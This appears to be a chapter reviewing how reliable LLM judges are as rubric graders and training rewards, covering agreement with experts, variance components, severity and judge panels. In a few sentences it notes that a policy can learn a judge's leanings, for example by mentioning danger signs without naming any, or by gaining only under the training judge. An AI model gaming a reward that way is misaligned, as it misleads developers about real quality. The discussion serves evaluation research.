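*EgoForge* (2026), a paper on generating first-person video, gives an example from a training reward. Three models scored the same 300 videos. The intraclass correlation, the share of score variance that comes from differences between the videos, was 0.60 for a single judge and 0.82 for the average of the three, as the formula predicts. Training used one judge, so 0.60 is the relevant figure.

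### Human and AI raters of Chinese essays

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied the method to 120 essays by 30 American college students of Chinese. Each student wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained human raters and seven language models scored every essay from 0 to 6. For the overall scores on the stories, the components that matter here are:

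| Source of variance | Human raters | AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.345 |
| Raters (severity) | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| Students × tasks | 0.093 | 0.130 |
| Students × raters | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| Students × tasks × raters, and the remainder | 0.068 | 0.311 |

The AI raters differed less in average severity than the human raters did, but they disagreed more about which students were better. With one story and one rater, the coefficient is 0.286 / (0.286 + 0.093 + 0.059 + 0.068) = 0.57 for humans and 0.39 for AI. With two stories of the same kind and two raters, it rises to 0.755 for humans and 0.646 for AI. Song and colleagues obtained 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI when they averaged scores over both kinds of writing, with two tasks of each kind and two raters.

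A training reward describes a single response, so its reliability requires a different calculation using the same table. With the task fixed, the students × tasks component counts as a real difference between responses, and reliability for one rater rises to 0.75 for humans and 0.54 for AI. Averaging four AI raters would raise the AI figure to 0.82. The reliability reported for the same AI scores can therefore be 0.39, 0.54 or 0.82, depending on which facets vary and how many raters contribute.

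The study is small, its human components involved only two people, and its models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are much weaker than current judges. Its method therefore applies to current judges better than its numerical results do.

### Repeating the same call

The occasion is the easiest facet to vary, because a developer only has to run the judge again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each scored two responses to each of 29 questions on a scale from 1 to 10, repeating this 50 times per response. The intraclass correlation for a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, noise between repeated scores accounted for 44.7% of the variance.

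The noise in a single score had a standard deviation of 0.60 points, so the noise in the difference between two single scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. That is much larger than the average gap between the two responses to a question, which was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When Yagubyan asked the judges to pick the better response instead, 13.6% of the choices differed from the majority choice for that question. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero reduced this to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

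Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A narrow range of quality lowers an intraclass correlation, as it lowered KR-20 in Zhu's simulation, so the same judges would have looked more reliable on a more varied set. Verdicts on single criteria can also be far more consistent than overall scores. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) collected three independent verdicts on each criterion for each response, and on average only 1.27% differed from the consensus. Their judge for training was GPT-5.5, a much newer model, which may also explain some of this consistency.

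Rerunning a judge cannot reveal mistakes it makes every time. In a pilot with 20 answers, Zhu's judge gave identical scores in two runs, which yields a reliability of 1.000. A judge that always answered "met" would have the same reliability.

### Rewording the instructions

Zhu proposes varying the wording of the judge's instructions while keeping the criteria and the responses the same. Even a judge that never changes its verdict under one wording may change it under another. Zhu simulated such a judge with three wordings, and the coefficient averaged 0.865. But 90% of the coefficients from single studies fell between 0.667 and 0.988, so three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

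Studies of real judges disagree about how much wording matters. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority choice changed in 5 of 20 cases. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats models and prompting strategies as facets in a generalizability study and attributes only a small part of the variance to the prompts.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made smaller changes. They gave seven judges the original instructions and three variants, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. They then fitted a graded response model, which exam boards use to separate the difficulty of questions from the ability of students:

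$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k\mid\theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})\right)}$$

The left side is the probability that sample $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ under wording $p$. Each sample has the same quality, $\theta_j$, under every wording. Each wording has its own sharpness, $\alpha_p$, and thresholds, $\beta_{pk}$, which mark the quality needed for each score. If a judge becomes stricter when its instructions contain typing errors, the thresholds for that wording rise while the qualities stay the same.

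Choi and colleagues derived two tests from this model. The first looks at how widely quality varies among samples with the same score, and requires this spread to differ by less than 10% between wordings. The second uses marginal reliability:

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_j)+\operatorname{E}[\sigma_j^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the estimated qualities, and $\sigma_j^2$ is the uncertainty of each estimate. Choi and colleagues accept a judge if $\rho$ exceeds 0.7. No judge passed both tests on every criterion.

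Choi and colleagues interpret a low $\rho$ as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that $\rho$ also depends on how much the samples differ, so a capable judge can fall below 0.7 on a set of similar samples. Choi and colleagues' own results support this objection. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the same dialogues, its $\rho$ was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. All seven judges had a $\rho$ between 0.34 and 0.53 on the yes-or-no question of whether dialogues were understandable. The question or the dialogues are a more likely cause of these low values than a lack of capability in all seven models.

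A high $\rho$ also does not guarantee that a judge agrees with human raters. On image tasks, the judges had $\rho$ values of 0.80 to 0.96, yet their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. Applying the 0.7 cut-off would therefore have excluded GPT-4o for using a coarse scale while keeping these judges.

### Reliability within a rollout group

For training, reliability has to be measured within rollout groups, where it is usually lower than across the whole training set. Judging each response several times can partly offset this.

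Suppose true rewards across the whole training set have a variance of 0.04. Of this, 0.03 lies between prompts and 0.01 among responses to the same prompt. The judge adds independent errors with a variance of 0.01.

| | True variance | Error variance | Reliability, one judgment | Reliability, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across all prompts | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Within a rollout group | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

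An error variance of 0.01 is realistic. Zhu's judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. If a judge made errors independently at that rate on each of the five verdicts in the fever example, the rubric's weights would produce an error variance of almost exactly 0.01.

A reliability of 0.50 means that half the variance in scores within the group is noise. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, the judge puts about one pair of responses in four in the wrong order. Averaging four independent judgments cuts the error variance to 0.0025, which brings reliability back to 0.80 and reduces misordered pairs to about 15%. It also requires four times as many calls to the judge, and judging was already the longest stage of each training step that Yazdani and colleagues timed.

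Rewards can vary even less within real groups than in this example. When Yazdani and colleagues sampled groups of eight responses and computed rubric rewards, only 15.7% of the total variance lay within groups for medical prompts and 17.6% for science prompts. If overall reliability were 0.90, seven eighths of the judging error would fall within groups and the rest would shift the group averages. Reliability within the medical groups would then be only about 0.44.

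The ranking in a group also depends on only some of the rubric's criteria, because a criterion can't affect the ranking if every response gets the same verdict on it. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, 52% to 80% of criteria had the same verdict for every response in a group, depending on the dataset and the policy.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a similar gap in a judge's agreement with reference scores. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses but at only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Coarse scoring was part of the problem, since GPT-5 gave identical scores to two thirds of the pairs of responses. These responses came from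 several models and settings, whereas a rollout group comes from a single policy and may be more uniform.

Reliability within groups can also fall during training if the policy's responses become more alike, because the true variance shrinks while the judge's error stays the same.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If a judge credits the same response with a missing statement on every call, the average of four calls contains the same error as one. Split the error variance into a repeated part $\sigma^2_s$ and a random part $\sigma^2_e$, and the average of $k$ calls has an error variance of

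$$\sigma^2_s+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{k}$$

Suppose that in the rollout group above, 0.006 of the 0.01 error variance is repeated across calls and 0.004 is random. Averaging four calls then raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.59, and no number of calls can raise it above 0.625.

A study of repeated calls would not reveal this problem because errors that repeat from call to call are treated as real differences. If those errors are unrelated to quality, the variance that stays the same across calls is 0.01 + 0.006 = 0.016, and the estimated reliability would be 0.016/0.020 = 0.80. For the average of four calls, the estimate would be 0.94, although the true reliability is 0.59.

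A judge can rank a whole group of responses in one call instead of scoring each response separately. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) compared the two procedures on 500 prompts with eight responses each, assigning the rewards four times, and reports that rewards from the joint ranking varied less. The joint ranking reduces random variation, but it could still favour the same undeserving response each time.

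Using different judges can reduce errors that one judge repeats, as long as the others don't share them, but it can also add a weaker judge's errors. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical prompts with several judges and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics. Training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone led to a score of 0.296, and with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone, 0.338. Training with the plain average of the two judges' rewards led to 0.307, well below the score with the better judge alone.

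Liu and colleagues got a better result by using the disagreement between the judges. When the two judges' ratings of a response were far apart, Liu and colleagues replaced its reward with the average of the group's other rewards, so that its advantage was zero and the policy learned nothing from it. This affected about 5% of responses and raised the score to 0.347. The method cannot catch an error that both judges make, because their ratings agree.

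## How closely do LLM judges and human experts agree?

If every LLM judge makes the same error, only a comparison with human experts will reveal it. Several research groups have therefore had experts and judges mark the same responses on the same criteria. Judges agreed with experts at a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Experts' agreement with one another ranged from 0.36 to 0.91, so the same judge can look as good as an expert in one study and much worse in another.

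### What the studies measured

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 legal and financial questions, each with a rubric written by a professional in the field. For 101 of the questions, two experts and three LLM judges marked responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every criterion. The kappa between the two experts was 0.589. The average kappa between a judge and an expert was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

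*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to the Japanese health system. Two physicians independently marked one response per consultation. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that both read in the same wording, with a kappa of 0.512. A group centred on physicians then settled the disagreements, producing 997 gold verdicts. Hisada and colleagues tested nine judge configurations, built on five models, against these verdicts.

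In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote rubrics for report-length tasks and marked three models' responses. Two more specialists in the same field re-marked 1,127 of the verdicts. Agreement reached 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI-written search summaries against HealthBench rubrics. To check its grading, they repeated HealthBench's own test on 3,000 cases that physicians had already marked. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians.

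Kappa and macro-F1 are easier to compare than they look. If two raters say "met" equally often, then

$$\kappa = 2\times\text{macro-F1}-1$$

Kappa is somewhat higher than the converted value if one rater says "met" more often than the other. For the two Japanese physicians, the macro-F1 of 0.756 converts to exactly the reported kappa of 0.512. Where a study gives only macro-F1, the table shows the converted kappa, marked with ≈.

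| Study | What the raters marked | Expert with expert | Judge with expert | Judge with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,000 cases, general medical criteria | ≈0.36 | ≈0.41 (GPT-4.1) | |
| Hisada and colleagues | Japanese medical consultations | 0.51 | 0.59 to 0.70, against settled gold verdicts | 0.72 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 101 legal and financial tasks | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.61 | |
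| Wang and colleagues | Reports in four professional fields | 0.91 | ≈0.58 (best judge) | |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | 819 verdicts on chemistry answers | | 0.59 | |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | 2,793 verdicts on research reports | | | 0.53 |

Three of these studies used GPT-4.1 as a judge, and its kappa with experts was about 0.41 on HealthBench, 0.53 on ProfBench and 0.61 on PRBench. A judge's agreement figure from one study therefore doesn't generalize well to another.

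The two PRBench figures for agreement between experts are inconsistent. Akyürek and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.813 and a kappa of 0.589, but that macro-F1 would require a kappa of at least 0.626 on the same verdicts. The experts agree with each other slightly more than any judge agrees with them if the macro-F1 is right, but slightly less than GPT-4.1 and o4-mini do if the kappa is right. The gap is small either way, so the conclusion that these two judges are about on a par with the experts still holds.

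### Why experts agree in one study and not in another

Differences in the criteria probably explain much of the spread in agreement. In ProfBench, experts had to justify each criterion they wrote, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Each criterion also had to be usable without the original question. One chemistry criterion is a pH of 9.05 ± 0.05, which leaves little room for disagreement. The HealthBench check, by contrast, uses 34 general criteria that apply across many conversations, including one on emergency referral, and the physician has to decide what each one requires in a particular case.

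Rao and Callison-Burch show that agreement can depend heavily on the criteria, even when the rater stays the same. Their judge's kappa with the human graders was 0.83 on one chemistry question and 0.44 on another. On the first, students had to find the errors in a classmate's answer, and a reader can easily see whether they did. The second had one criterion for a full explanation of a relationship and another for a partial one. In a separate run, the judge matched the human graders on only 5 of 32 verdicts on the "partial" criterion, mostly because it gave credit where they gave none. The human graders probably treated the two criteria as alternatives, whereas a literal reader would say that a full explanation also contains a partial one. An expert new to the rubric could easily make the same mistake.

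Small differences in wording matter too. The Japanese physicians reviewed the criteria as they graded, and their final wording differed from each other's for 66 criteria. The published percentages imply that they agreed on only 38 of those 66 verdicts, or 58%. Excluding these criteria raised kappa from 0.488 to 0.512.

Measured agreement also depends on whether the raters worked independently. Neither of the Japanese physicians had created the case they marked, and each judged the response separately. In ProfBench, a reviewer had already approved the first expert's verdicts before two other specialists were asked to "re-annotate" them. Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether these specialists could see the original marks and written justifications. If they could, they may have accepted some verdicts without reaching them independently, and the kappa of 0.912 would partly reflect their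 willingness to accept a colleague's judgment.

A lopsided share of "met" verdicts can lower kappa, as shown earlier. For the Japanese physicians, 48% of the gold verdicts were "met", so imbalance doesn't explain the low kappa. When physicians in the same project reviewed the criteria themselves, they agreed 93.7% of the time, but kappa was close to zero because they approved nearly everything. The chemistry judge likewise matched 93% of the human verdicts on whether students said that elements combine to form compounds, but kappa was zero.

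Finally, researchers can raise agreement by dropping disputed criteria. If Hisada and colleagues had kept only the 689 criteria on which both physicians gave the same verdict, agreement between the physicians would have been perfect by construction. The LLM judges would probably have agreed with the physicians more often too, because the hard cases would have been removed. Hisada and colleagues instead settled the disputes, which kept the hard cases but replaced two conflicting verdicts with one.

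Whether experts approve of a rubric's criteria is separate from whether they agree on which responses meet them. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria in PRBench. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning experts approved 84% of the rubrics that a language model had extracted from research papers. But two people can both approve of the criterion "the framework should be scalable" and still disagree about whether a given research plan meets it.

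Goel and colleagues also trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the untrained model as the judge. Experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. This is good evidence that the rewards favored better plans on the whole, but it doesn't show much about how accurate single verdicts were, since random errors largely cancel over a training run.

### Is a judge good enough if it matches the experts?

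Developers often treat the level of agreement between experts as a human ceiling for LLM judges. They reason that a judge can't be expected to agree with experts more than the experts agree with one another, so a judge that matches that level is as good as anyone could ask for. Akyürek and colleagues use this comparison to choose a judge, and Agnoli and colleagues cite it in support of GPT-4.1.

Low agreement between experts does limit how well a judge can do, since no judge can agree with two competent physicians who read a criterion differently. But in that case, the low figure mainly points to a problem with the criterion. A developer who accepts a judge because experts agree at only 0.36 has lowered the standard for the judge, when rewriting the rubric might have been better.

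A judge can agree with gold verdicts more closely than two experts agree with each other, because the expert figure includes both experts' errors and the judge's figure includes only its own. As a rough correction, the relation from Casabianca and colleagues implies that if two experts are equally accurate and make independent errors, each one's agreement with the correct verdict is about the square root of their agreement with each other. For the Japanese physicians, whose agreement with each other was 0.512, this gives 0.72.

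All nine judges in that study beat the physicians' 0.512, which sounds impressive. But their own kappas with the gold verdicts ran from 0.59 to 0.70, so every one of them fell a little short of the estimate for a single physician. The macro-F1 values tell the same story:

| Compared with the gold verdicts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Physician B | 0.898 |
| Physician A | 0.858 |
| Best judge (Qwen3.8-27B, no thinking) | 0.851 |
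| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 |
| Weakest judge (GPT-6.1-Sol) | 0.795 |
| *The two physicians with each other* | *0.756* |

The comparison with the gold verdicts favours the physicians, because those verdicts were based on their own marks. But the square-root estimate, which doesn't use the gold verdicts, also gives a single physician a macro-F1 of about 0.86. Since "met" and "not met" were almost equally common, a judge at the supposed ceiling of 0.756 would get about 24 verdicts in 100 wrong, compared with about 14 for a physician.

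PRBench and the HealthBench check avoid this problem by comparing the judge with individual experts. If the judge agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another, that suggests it is equally accurate, as long as its errors are independent of theirs. Even so, whether the judge matches the experts can depend on the sample. Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored higher than the physicians, at 0.707 to 0.681. Hisada and colleagues tested judges prompted in English on the 412 cases from the same public file that belonged to consultations they had adapted. Those judges scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians agreed with one another at 0.728.

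Even the more favourable result leaves much room for improvement, since by the same square-root estimate a judge that was always correct would score about 0.80 against individual physicians in the larger sample. The check also covers only the general criteria, whereas 85% of the 41,180 criteria that GPT-4.1 later graded for Agnoli and colleagues were each specific to one conversation. The check doesn't measure whether those are easier or harder to judge.

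### The same agreement with different errors

Suppose that an expert marks 100 responses on one criterion and accepts 50. A second expert and a judge then mark the same responses.

| | Second expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a response that the first expert rejected | 10 | 20 |
| Rejects a response that the first expert accepted | 10 | 0 |
| **Percent agreement** | 80% | 80% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
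| **Share of rejected responses that get credit** | 20% | 40% |

The judge agrees with the first expert exactly as often as the second expert does, but all its disagreements are responses that it credits and the first expert rejected. This isn't necessarily worse for training. The judge credits every response that the first expert accepted and 40% of the rest, a difference of 60 percentage points. The second expert's rates are 80% and 20%, which is the same difference. The judge's errors become a problem if the 20 extra responses it credits have something in common. For example, if they all mention danger signs without naming any, the policy can learn to do that.

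Experts have such leanings too, but these often differ from one expert to another. A single LLM judge applies the same leaning to every response in a training run.

On ProfBench, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (without thinking) both had a macro-F1 of 76.3%. However, GPT-4.1 marked criteria as met about 5 percentage points more often than the experts did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 4 to 7 points less often. A developer who looked only at macro-F1 would have no reason to prefer either judge.

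All nine judges in the Japanese study were stricter than the gold verdicts. Qwen3.8-27B with medium thinking and Claude Sonnet 5.5 without thinking had nearly the same macro-F1, 0.825 and 0.824. But on a scale where a response that meets every positive criterion and commits no fault scores 1, Qwen scored consultations 0.08 too low on average and Claude scored them 0.19 too low. GPT-6.1-Sol also beat the physicians' agreement on single criteria, but it missed the gold score by 0.261 on average, more than the 0.235 by which the two physicians' scores differed from each other. Errors on single criteria add up across a rubric when they go in the same direction, instead of partly cancelling.

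High average agreement can also hide weak agreement in one subject. The best judge on ProfBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro-F1 of 87% in physics but 70% in chemistry, equivalent to kappas of about 0.75 and 0.40. A developer who trained a policy on both subjects and relied on the combined figure would greatly overestimate the reliability of the chemistry rewards.

Close agreement on a model's overall score is even weaker evidence. The judge that Wang and colleagues finally chose had a macro-F1 of 78.7%, yet its overall scores for the three models were within 1.3 percentage points of the experts'. Each overall score averages many verdicts, so wrongly giving credit and wrongly denying it offset each other. Each response in a rollout group is scored on only a few verdicts, so far less of the error cancels out.

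### When two judges read the same reports

A developer without access to experts can still compare LLM judges with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade research reports by three AI systems on 65 questions. The kappa of 0.53 in the table is an average over criteria of different importance. Kappa was 0.48 for criteria with a weight of 1, which the benchmark's designers regarded as nice to have, 0.57 for those with a weight of 2, and 0.53 for core findings, which had a weight of 3. The judges agreed least on the criteria that count least toward a weighted reward, which is mildly reassuring, but their agreement on core findings was hardly better than the average.

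Disagreement also varied with the type of criterion. The judges disagreed on 28% of verdicts for criteria that called for critical analysis, such as whether a report assesses the limitations of a method. They disagreed on about 15% for criteria that asked for a list or for depth, though there were far fewer of these.

Agreement was also worse for better reports. Kappa was 0.65 for the system that both judges ranked last and 0.40 for the one that both ranked first. On the top system's core findings, it fell to 0.31. The judges agreed that weak reports left things out but disagreed more about how much strong reports covered. If the same pattern holds during training, a policy's rewards will become less reliable as the policy improves.

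In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash gave the verdict "met" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Gemini's leniency added 0.15 to the average score of one system but only 0.04 to that of another, so a developer couldn't correct for it by subtracting a constant. No expert settled the disputed verdicts, so it remains unknown whether Gemini was too lenient or Claude too strict.

Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant with only one of them. Gemini Deep Research led OpenAI's system by 0.073 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) and by 0.039 with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.22). In the benchmark's original evaluation, an older judge had put OpenAI's system slightly ahead.

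The two judges agreed much less on the order of the reports within single questions, which are closer to what GRPO compares. They ranked all three reports identically on only 15 of the 65 questions (23%), compared with 17% expected by chance if there were no ties. They chose the same best report on 57% of questions, compared with 33% by chance. The comparison covered only three systems, and their reports may often have been close in quality. Still, the judges' identical overall rankings gave almost no indication of how often they would reward different responses to the same prompt.

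Some disagreement between judges arises because a judge's verdicts can vary from one call to the next. In the Japanese study, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash disagreed on 14% of verdicts. When Qwen marked the same responses again with the same criteria, 7% of its verdicts changed.

### What panels of judges add

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A weak member can cancel that gain. If one of the three guesses at random, its vote matters only when the other two disagree, and then it picks a side by chance. The panel's accuracy is then the average of the other two judges' accuracies, which is lower than that of the better judge.

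Rao and Callison-Burch ran a similar experiment on synthetic chatbot conversations, each graded on six criteria, most with four or five levels. They combined Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

| Judge | Exact agreement with the reference labels | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.4% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.0% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.4% | 0.00 |
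| Majority vote of the three | 57.1% | 0.63 |

The panel cost more than Gemini 3 Flash alone and got more verdicts wrong. But its total scores were slightly closer to the reference scores, with a typical error of 0.200 instead of 0.213. A policy trains on the total score, so this small gain might matter more than the loss on single verdicts, but one run isn't enough to establish a difference that small. A panel of three equally strong models might do better, but this experiment didn't test one.

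Taking a vote over repeated calls to one judge did little to improve agreement. Three or five calls to Gemini 3 Flash raised its exact agreement by at most 1.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-nano did 2 to 4 points worse. In the training experiment by Liu and colleagues, averaging the rewards of a stronger and a weaker judge produced a worse policy than using the stronger judge alone, which is consistent with the mixed panel's result.

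The voting rule affects the balance between false accepts and false rejects. If a developer accepted a criterion only when both judges of the research reports marked it "met", the rule would overturn 452 of Gemini 3 Flash's acceptances and 148 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The combined verdicts would be stricter than either judge's and closer to Claude's. Accepting a criterion when either judge marked it "met" would make the verdicts more lenient than either judge's and closer to Gemini's. A developer who worries more about false accepts than false rejects can therefore require both judges to accept. But a majority vote of the nine judges in the Japanese study would probably still be too strict, because all nine tend to be too strict.

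Panels may be more useful for evaluating a trained model than for training it. Goel and colleagues trained with a single judge but used a jury of stronger models to evaluate the resulting plans in medicine and other sciences. If scores rise sharply under the training judge but not under outside judges, the policy may have learned the training judge's preferences. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a small check of this kind on a model trained with rubric rewards. The gain was 0.039 under the training judge. Under a second judge, which graded newly written responses, it was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

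Adding a second judge can also help an expert choose which verdicts to check. On the research reports, an expert could have reviewed only the 600 verdicts the judges disagreed on, rather than all 2,793, and caught the errors that only one judge made. To find errors that both made, the expert would also need to check a random sample of the 2,193 verdicts they agreed on.

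## How much do judges differ in severity, and does it affect training?

Two judges can rank responses the same way and still give very different scores because one is stricter. LLM judges can differ in severity far more than trained human raters do. GRPO removes much of this difference because it only compares responses within a rollout group. Some of it remains because a stricter judge of yes-or-no criteria changes the gaps between the responses' scores as well as their average.

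### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual tool for separating a rater's severity from the quality of the work is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to language models. For response $n$, criterion $i$, judge $j$ and score $k$, the model is

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\alpha_j-\delta_i-\tau_k$$

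The left side is the log-odds that the judge gives the score $k$ and not the one just below it. The unit is the logit, and one extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The terms on the right are:

- $\theta_n$, the quality of the response.
- $\alpha_j$, the severity of the judge. A higher value lowers the chance of a high score for every response.
- $\delta_i$, the difficulty of the criterion.
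- $\tau_k$, the threshold for the step from $k-1$ to $k$, such as the step from "partially satisfied" to "satisfied".

A met or not-met verdict has only one step, so its threshold can be set to zero. The probability of "met" is then

$$P(\text{met})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_n-\alpha_j-\delta_i)}}$$

If a response has quality 2 and a criterion has difficulty 1, a judge of severity 0 marks the criterion as met 73% of the time, while a judge of severity 1 does so 50% of the time.

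To estimate severity, researchers need several judges who grade at least some of the same responses. Otherwise a low average could mean either a strict judge or weak responses. With a single judge, severity can't be separated from the difficulty of the criteria, because the verdicts depend only on the sum of the two. The training method of Yazdani and colleagues estimates the difficulty of each criterion from one judge's verdicts and has no term for severity, so a strict judge makes the criteria look harder.

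The model also makes strong assumptions. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that it assumes all raters are equally consistent and each rater is equally severe towards every subject. Their model adds terms for raters who are unusually strict on one item or towards one subject, and for the influence of the work a rater saw just before. An LLM judge that grades each response in a fresh call can't be influenced by the previous response. But it can easily be stricter about some criteria or kinds of response than others, and those differences matter most for training.

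### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli measured the severity of 12 LLM judges from four providers, and fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting scores. All 12 judges graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Only 11 graded the 1,400 English student essays, because Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable. Each judge scored each of its essays three times.

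ENEM scores run from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53, but their average scores were 149 points apart, so a developer who selected judges by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity.

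On the English essays, the two trained human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the eleven judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven raters will tend to span a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'. On the Chinese essays that Song and colleagues studied, however, severity varied less among the AI raters than among the human raters.

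Sunkavalli's variance components also show how much reliability improves when scores are used only to compare essays graded by the same judge. Among ENEM essays on the same prompt, real differences between essays had a variance of 13,716. Differences in judges' overall severity added 4,048, and differences in how strict they were on particular prompts added 245. Judges' disagreements about particular essays added 3,471, and variation between repeated calls added 1,877. If all of these count as error, one score from a randomly chosen judge has a reliability of 0.59. If one judge grades all the essays and only the differences between scores matter, severity no longer counts as error and reliability rises to 0.72. Both figures measure consistency among LLM judges, not agreement with people.

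Newer versions of a judge often had a different severity:

| Change of judge | Shift in average ENEM score | Change in QWK with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

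As the last column shows, agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which a new version of the judge changes severity while agreement stays the same. A developer who tracked QWK would therefore have had some warning, though QWK alone doesn't show whether the judge became stricter or more lenient.

Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with human scores, but this prediction failed too. Some neighbouring judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the QWK scale, and chance could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The test was too weak to rule out smaller effects.

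Repeated calls made the judges' scores stable but not accurate. Nine of the 12 judges needed only one call to reach a reliability of 0.80 across repeated calls, and the other three needed two. But the best judge's average over three calls was closer to a trained rater's scores than a second trained rater's were on only one of the four English essay sets.

The judges had to answer in at most 100 tokens, which left little room for reasoning before the score, and newer models have since replaced most of them. Student essays also differ from a policy's responses. But the problem persists in newer models, as the uniformly strict judges in the Japanese medical study show.

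### Severity depends on the task and the criterion

Judges that are strict in one task can be lenient in another. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. More than 200 people had already rated each comment. All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, which here means that they called comments hateful more readily. Sunkavalli's judges, which graded essays, were nearly all more severe than the human raters. Because a high score is favorable for an essay but unfavorable for a comment, the models in both studies judged the text more harshly than people did. If a rubric mixes desirable features with pitfalls, the same judge could be severe on some items and lenient on others.

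Judges of software agents are more often too lenient than too strict. *OSReward* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if an agent has completed a task on a computer. Most judges accepted nearly everything, including failures, while a smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was strict. In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task.

Severity can also vary between criteria. When Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a separate severity for each model on each question, 30 of the 90 estimates differed significantly from the model's overall severity. The models generally applied the overall label "hate speech" too often and too rarely rated comments as dehumanising people or calling for violence. A reading of the largest disagreements suggested that the models interpreted the wording of the extreme questions more literally than people did.

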